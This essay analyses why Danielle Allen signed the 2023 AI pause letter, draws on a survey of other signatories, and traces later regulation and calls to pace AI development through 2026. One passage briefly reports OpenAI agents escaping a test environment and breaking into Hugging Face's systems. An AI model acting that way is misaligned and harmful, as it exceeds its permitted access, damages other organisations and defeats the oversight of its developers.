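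Allen agreed with much of this. The 2021 paper criticises the myth of autonomous machines for hiding the human labour behind them, and the second danger Allen names is the last item on Gebru's list. She also knew who else had signed the letter. In the passage reproduced by the Genetic Literacy Project, she describes the signatories as technologists, academics and "even controversial visionaries such as Elon Musk".

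The most likely explanation is that Allen judged the letter by its demands, while Gebru judged it by the picture of AI it spread. The demands, which included audits, capable regulators and legal liability, suited Allen well, and the pause itself would have restrained the small group of engineers she objected to. Her argument did not depend on digital minds being real or imminent.

By signing, though, Allen put her name to a description of AI that she had reason to distrust. The letter's "nonhuman minds" that might outsmart people are very close to the idea of a single, surpassable intelligence, which Allen and her co-authors had called a mistake. They had also warned that efforts to restrain such systems could make the project of building them look respectable.

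Others also supported a pause despite reservations. Platformer's *The AI industry really should slow down a little* calls several criticisms of the letter "good and necessary" but supports a brief pause because AI might soon change faster than society can process. A signatory whose essay Ripon Media circulated saw little risk that existing systems would soon threaten humankind, but signed because companies were deploying large models faster than anyone could understand them.

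### Why other people signed

Struckman and Kupiec's paper is the best evidence on how common this was. They wrote it for a course in spring 2023, when they were computer science students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). They emailed the first hundred signatories with public addresses and nearly every early signatory from MIT. They sent 143 emails and received 37 contributions, 21 through half-hour interviews and the rest as answers to written questions. All the interviewees read and approved how the paper represented them.

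Almost none of them had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed. A large majority did not expect the apocalypse that parts of the letter describe. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line" but valued a public statement from technology leaders that AI was too important to leave to the free market. Others wanted to alert regulators or the public. Peter Reiner, a professor of psychiatry, thought the letter gave companies "some cover" for being cautious, since a company that slows down alone may lose to its rivals.

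Several participants gave reasons that sound like Allen's. Benjamin Rosman, a South African computer scientist, feared that democracies could not withstand the volume of AI-generated misinformation. Reiner thought a few companies were close to becoming more powerful than the largest nation states. An anonymous respondent asked whether society should keep leaving deployment decisions to a small number of technology executives. The paper does not name Allen as a participant, so she and they seem to have reached these views separately.

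The study has serious limits, and Struckman and Kupiec admit to an "exceptionally small sample size" and to sampling bias. About three-quarters of the people they emailed did not reply, and MIT was overrepresented by design. In the main text, they usually report what "many" or "several" people thought, without exact numbers. Most of the conversations took place in late April and early May, when it was already clear that no pause was coming, so some people may have remembered their hopes as lower than they had been.

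Even so, the result is hard to dismiss entirely. If the "large majority" who did not foresee an apocalypse was 28 of the 37, and everyone who failed to reply did foresee one, the doubters would still make up about a fifth of the 143 people contacted. Some doubters may have signed because of a small chance of extinction, as Koppel's reasoning would allow, but the interviews are mostly about misinformation, jobs, bad engineering and corporate power. Allen was therefore fairly typical in signing for reasons other than the letter's most frightening passages, as many early signatories did.

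## What happened after the letter and where Allen's views went

No leading laboratory announced the pause that the letter asked for. Google said in May 2023 that it was training Gemini, its competitor to GPT-4, and began releasing it that December. Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, launched his own AI company in July, more than two months before the proposed pause would have ended. Altman had said in April that OpenAI was not yet training GPT-5, but he presented this as the company's own plan rather than a concession to the letter.

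By November, Allen was defending the letter on the grounds that it had gained policymakers' attention and pushed them to start regulating AI, according to The Daily Targum's paraphrase of the Rutgers talk. There is much better evidence that the letter got their attention than that it changed what they did.

### From the letter to the law

In April 2023, twelve members of the European Parliament responded to the open letter with their own. They found some of the open letter's statements alarmist but agreed with its core message, and they asked for an international summit on AI. US senators raised the proposed pause with Altman at a hearing in May.

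On regulation, the obvious candidate is the executive order that President Biden signed on 30 October, sixteen days before Allen spoke. According to the Targum, Allen described it as requiring technology firms to register with the government. The order was narrower. Companies had to tell the government when they trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, a level probably no model had yet reached, and to share the results of their safety tests. They did not have to get a licence or stop anything.

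Like the letter, the order was aimed mainly at systems beyond GPT-4 and dealt with tracking large training runs and labelling synthetic material. But officials were working on AI before the letter. The White House had published a "Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights" in October 2022, and NIST had released its risk framework in January 2023. NTIA's request for comments came out about two weeks after the letter made the news, which is probably too soon for the letter to have prompted it. Altman's Senate testimony, the Statement on AI Risk and seven companies' voluntary promises to the White House in July followed, while millions of people were trying ChatGPT.

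To show that the letter made a difference, Allen would need evidence such as an official crediting it or a draft that changed because of it. The Targum's account contains neither. The letter may well have made it easier for politicians to act, but similar action seven months later does not establish that it did.

Any effect the letter had in Washington was short-lived. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, and the states took over much of the work. California's law on the largest AI developers, in force since January 2026, requires them to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. New York's law takes effect in January 2027. These state laws are even harder to trace to the 2023 letter because they came so long after it. Lotz (2026) notes in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that politicians in Washington are still arguing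 over whether federal law should override such state rules.

The federal government returned to the subject in 2026, after Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, disclosed in April that an unreleased model had learned to find and exploit security flaws in widely used software. The disclosure "jolted" the Trump administration into acting as the industry's gatekeeper, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. If that account is right, this one demonstration of a dangerous ability influenced a reluctant government more than the open letter and its 30,000 signatures had.

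### Misinformation and jobs since 2023

Allen gave no dates or quantities for her predictions about misinformation and jobs, so later evidence can make them more or less plausible but can hardly refute them.

The 2024 elections were the first big test of fears about AI fakes. In *AI's Real Dangers for Democracy*, Jackson and Woolley (2025) recall that observers around the world had braced for the effects of generative AI, and argue that attention should now shift to longer-term risks. They would be unlikely to argue this if fakes had obviously decided a major election. But they predict dangers and do not measure how many voters AI deceived, so their essay cannot show that the fakes were harmless.

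They predict dangers close to those Allen described with Weyl in 2024. They fear that AI will replace genuine political communication, that wealth and power will be concentrated behind a façade of democracy, and that trustworthy sources of information will decline. They also want policymakers to rely less on people from the industry. These views support Allen's later theory better than they support the short-term warning about impersonation.

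A count of deceived voters would miss part of the damage, because a forged recording that persuades nobody may still leave people unsure which recordings are genuine. Allen thinks this kind of damage is already under way. She told Gultasli in 2026 that people were coming to see personalised feeds as "completely unreliable" and would fall back on people they know. That would protect them from some fakes, but Allen also expects it to make trusted messages harder to share widely.

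Allen's warning about jobs is just as hard to check. Programming has changed a great deal, at least inside the AI companies. Anthropic disclosed in June 2026 that Claude was writing more than 80% of its internal code, Axios reported. But a company that needs fewer hours for each program may write more programs with the same staff, so this does not show that anyone lost a job. Layoff counts would not settle the matter either, because companies choose what to blame for a layoff and the counts leave out people who were never hired. The national unemployment rate may barely change even in a bad year for young programmers.

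### Licences, state offices and a bill of rights

Allen went from supporting a temporary pause to proposing permanent institutions. In early 2025, on the Harvard Kennedy School podcast PolicyCast, she divided the risks of AI into two kinds. The first are comparable to risks that institutions already handle, such as discrimination and bias. She thought existing agencies could manage these if they hired people who understood the technology, examined tools in advance and piloted them before a full launch. She was more worried about the second kind, which she called "existential or macro systemic", because nobody knows what becomes possible with "human intelligence replicable at scale".

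To address these risks, Allen wanted the federal government to license the leading AI firms as it licenses national laboratories, and to make them report regularly on what they discover. The comparison is loose, because the government owns nearly all of its national laboratories and hires contractors to run them. A private nuclear reactor is a closer match because a company owns it, but a regulator can refuse or withdraw permission to operate it. Licensing would supply the test for readiness that the 2023 plan lacked, since a regulator could refuse permission until a company met its conditions. Someone would still have to write those conditions, which the podcast doesn't cover.

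Allen also encouraged governors to set up state offices that would use AI to make government more open, accountable and transparent, but would not regulate AI companies. She called this the "GOAT office", for the greatest government of all time, as a counterpart to DOGE, the cost-cutting department Musk was then running for President Trump. The proposal continues the idea behind her 2023 remarks on public comments. California, at least, has moved in that direction. It has the country's first state-run programme for public deliberation and a new law meant to make it last, according to a notice beside the Ash Center's *A Time for Choosing*.

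*A Roadmap for Governing AI* (2025), which Allen wrote with several colleagues, sets out the theory behind these proposals. It argues that AI governance should actively steer technology towards human flourishing, not only react to harm and defend the status quo. Allen made the same point on PolicyCast in terms of liberty, saying that most thinking on AI safety focuses on protecting people from interference, such as invasions of privacy, and neglects their freedom to vote, run for office and share in collective decisions.

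Allen's changing statements about Musk give a fair idea of how far the politics had moved. In 2023 he was one of the "controversial visionaries" who had signed the same letter. In a February 2025 speech in Paris, summarised by the Ash Center, Allen described DOGE as the work of an ideology in which a talented few deserve unchecked wealth and power. She also rejected effective altruism, a movement that includes many of the people who worry about extinction from AI, arguing that it would leave technical capacity in corporate hands and compensate everyone else with a safety net. In the 2026 interview, she used Musk's satellites as her example of a corporation having more political power than a nation-state.

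In that interview, Allen made her most ambitious proposal, a "formally articulated bill of rights against the powers of AI". The White House blueprint of 2022 had used a similar name for five nonbinding principles, but Allen wants legal protections. She told Gultasli that existing rights to free expression, association and freedom from warrantless searches already apply to AI, but that legal scholars should spell out what protecting them requires when AI makes surveillance so easy. She cited the EU's data-protection law as a model and called for a new era of trust-busting against the technology companies, like the one that broke up industrial monopolies in the early twentieth century.

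When Gultasli asked which reforms would let governments regulate AI on constitutional principles, Allen said that looking for a specific rule was "operating at the wrong level". She said the first need is "functional democratic governance", which in the United States means reducing the influence of money in politics and restoring voting rights. In her view, Europe's laws show that democracies in general can regulate AI, but the United States "doesn't have the capacity right now".

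Much of this continues Allen's 2023 argument. She still thinks that a few companies hold power that belongs to citizens, and she told Gultasli that the speed and "totalizing nature" of the change concern her most. But while in 2023 she wanted a pause first to give institutions time to improve, in 2026 she thinks better institutions have to come first, because only they can produce good rules.

If American institutions were too weak to govern AI, it is hard to see how they could have enforced the pause in the original plan. The letter did ask the laboratories to stop voluntarily, which would not require government action, but competition makes that unlikely. Anthropic dropped a promise to pause dangerous development. It reasoned, in a passage quoted by PC Gamer, that if careful companies stopped, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace".

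Allen can partly answer this objection, because stopping something usually takes less skill than governing it well. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that in the summer of 2026 Anthropic had to suspend two of its models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and officials forced OpenAI to delay the full launch of one of its models. These orders affected the use of finished models, not their training. But according to a post on the blog of the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI, the US government could already make US companies slow development with "essentially no further preparation".

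Nolan also reports that the administration did this with few rules and little transparency. Such a government could impose a pause, but it could also use one to favour friendly companies, and Allen believes power in Washington already lies with people "in bed with the tech companies". By Allen's own principles, then, a pause needs a state that is strong enough to enforce it and that citizens can hold to account. Electoral reform could take decades, which is a reason to want AI to slow down in the meantime. Allen did not make this argument in the interview or renew the call for a pause.

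### Later calls to slow down

Others renewed the call for a pause, and in October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a much stricter demand. Its *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a prohibition on developing AI that could significantly outperform all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. The ban would stay in place until there was broad scientific agreement that people could develop such AI safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". More than 71,000 people have signed.

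This gives the public a veto, which the 2023 letter did not, and ends the ban when a condition is met instead of on a set date. In the announcement, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), Yoshua Bengio explained that scientists would use the time to learn how to design systems that cannot harm people. But the statement does not define strong buy-in or name anyone to measure it. FLI pointed to a poll in which 64% of Americans thought superintelligence should wait for scientific agreement on safety, and only 5% supported the status quo of unregulated development. FLI's president, Max Tegmark, concluded that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence", which does not follow, because some of the 95% may have been unsure.

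Allen's deeper objection to polls, which she raised on PolicyCast, is that they make people choose from a few fixed options. She preferred tools such as Polis that let people answer in their own words. She also said on the podcast that there is no single intelligence for a superintelligence to surpass. The statement's demand for public consent therefore fits her views better than its description of the danger does. Hardin names Acemoglu among the signatories but not Allen, which is weak evidence that she did not sign, since there were so many signatures. No comment by her on the statement has come to light.

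In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A week later employees of the leading laboratories published the next appeal, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which 1,386 of them have now signed. It says that industry, government and society "may need the option to buy time" to address new risks, develop security measures and strengthen oversight. It asks the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools that a slowdown would need, but it does not ask anyone to slow down yet.

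That responds directly to Gates's doubt in 2023 that anyone could organise a pause. The employees want a way to slow or pause development to be in place before it is needed. They leave open who would decide to use it, although one of them, Jason Wolfe of OpenAI, came very close to Allen's position. In comments reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, Wolfe agreed that democratic processes should decide the pace, and added that this requires the public and policymakers to have the necessary information. As an outsider, Allen could not have signed the letter, and she does not seem to have commented on it.

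Altman, who had criticised the 2023 letter, told reporters that OpenAI had helped to shape the wording of this one. He also said on a podcast that developers might have to pace AI "to give ourselves enough time for society to harden". The AI Futures Project went further that July and proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040 and spreading power across more companies and countries, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported. This plan at least tries to address both of Allen's concerns, the speed of AI and the concentration of power.

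In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that a pause "made little sense" in 2023 because nobody had a good use for the time. In his view, models were then too weak to deceive people or act independently in any serious way, so studying them for those dangers would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

This is a reasonable objection to a pause for safety research, but a much weaker one to Allen's argument. She wanted the time for auditors, standards and public consultation, none of which required a more dangerous model. Amodei now also accepts something like her reason, writing that society must have a say and that more time for public deliberation is surely good.

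On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment (how well its behaviour matches what people intend). Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still calls pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable". Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, wants an immediate pause and an international deal because he thinks making the risk very small would take many years.

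Of these efforts, only Anthropic's involves a leading company holding back the training of its next model, and it gives the public the least say. The company chose the delay, its length and its purpose, and set aside none of the time for the public deliberation that Amodei had praised in September. After that first essay, Karpf (2026) asked in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* whether the AI industry should police itself at all, and pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race its chief executive wanted to slow. Allen had made much the same complaint about "a few engineers" in 2023, but she does not appear to have commented on the delay.

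Amodei does want governments to take over part of the decision. His proposed law would require testing by public agencies or organisations they license, and would block the training or release of models whose safeguards were inadequate for their abilities, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Allen's audits and licences would fit easily into such a law. For now, Anthropic itself will judge in January whether its safety work is good enough to start training.
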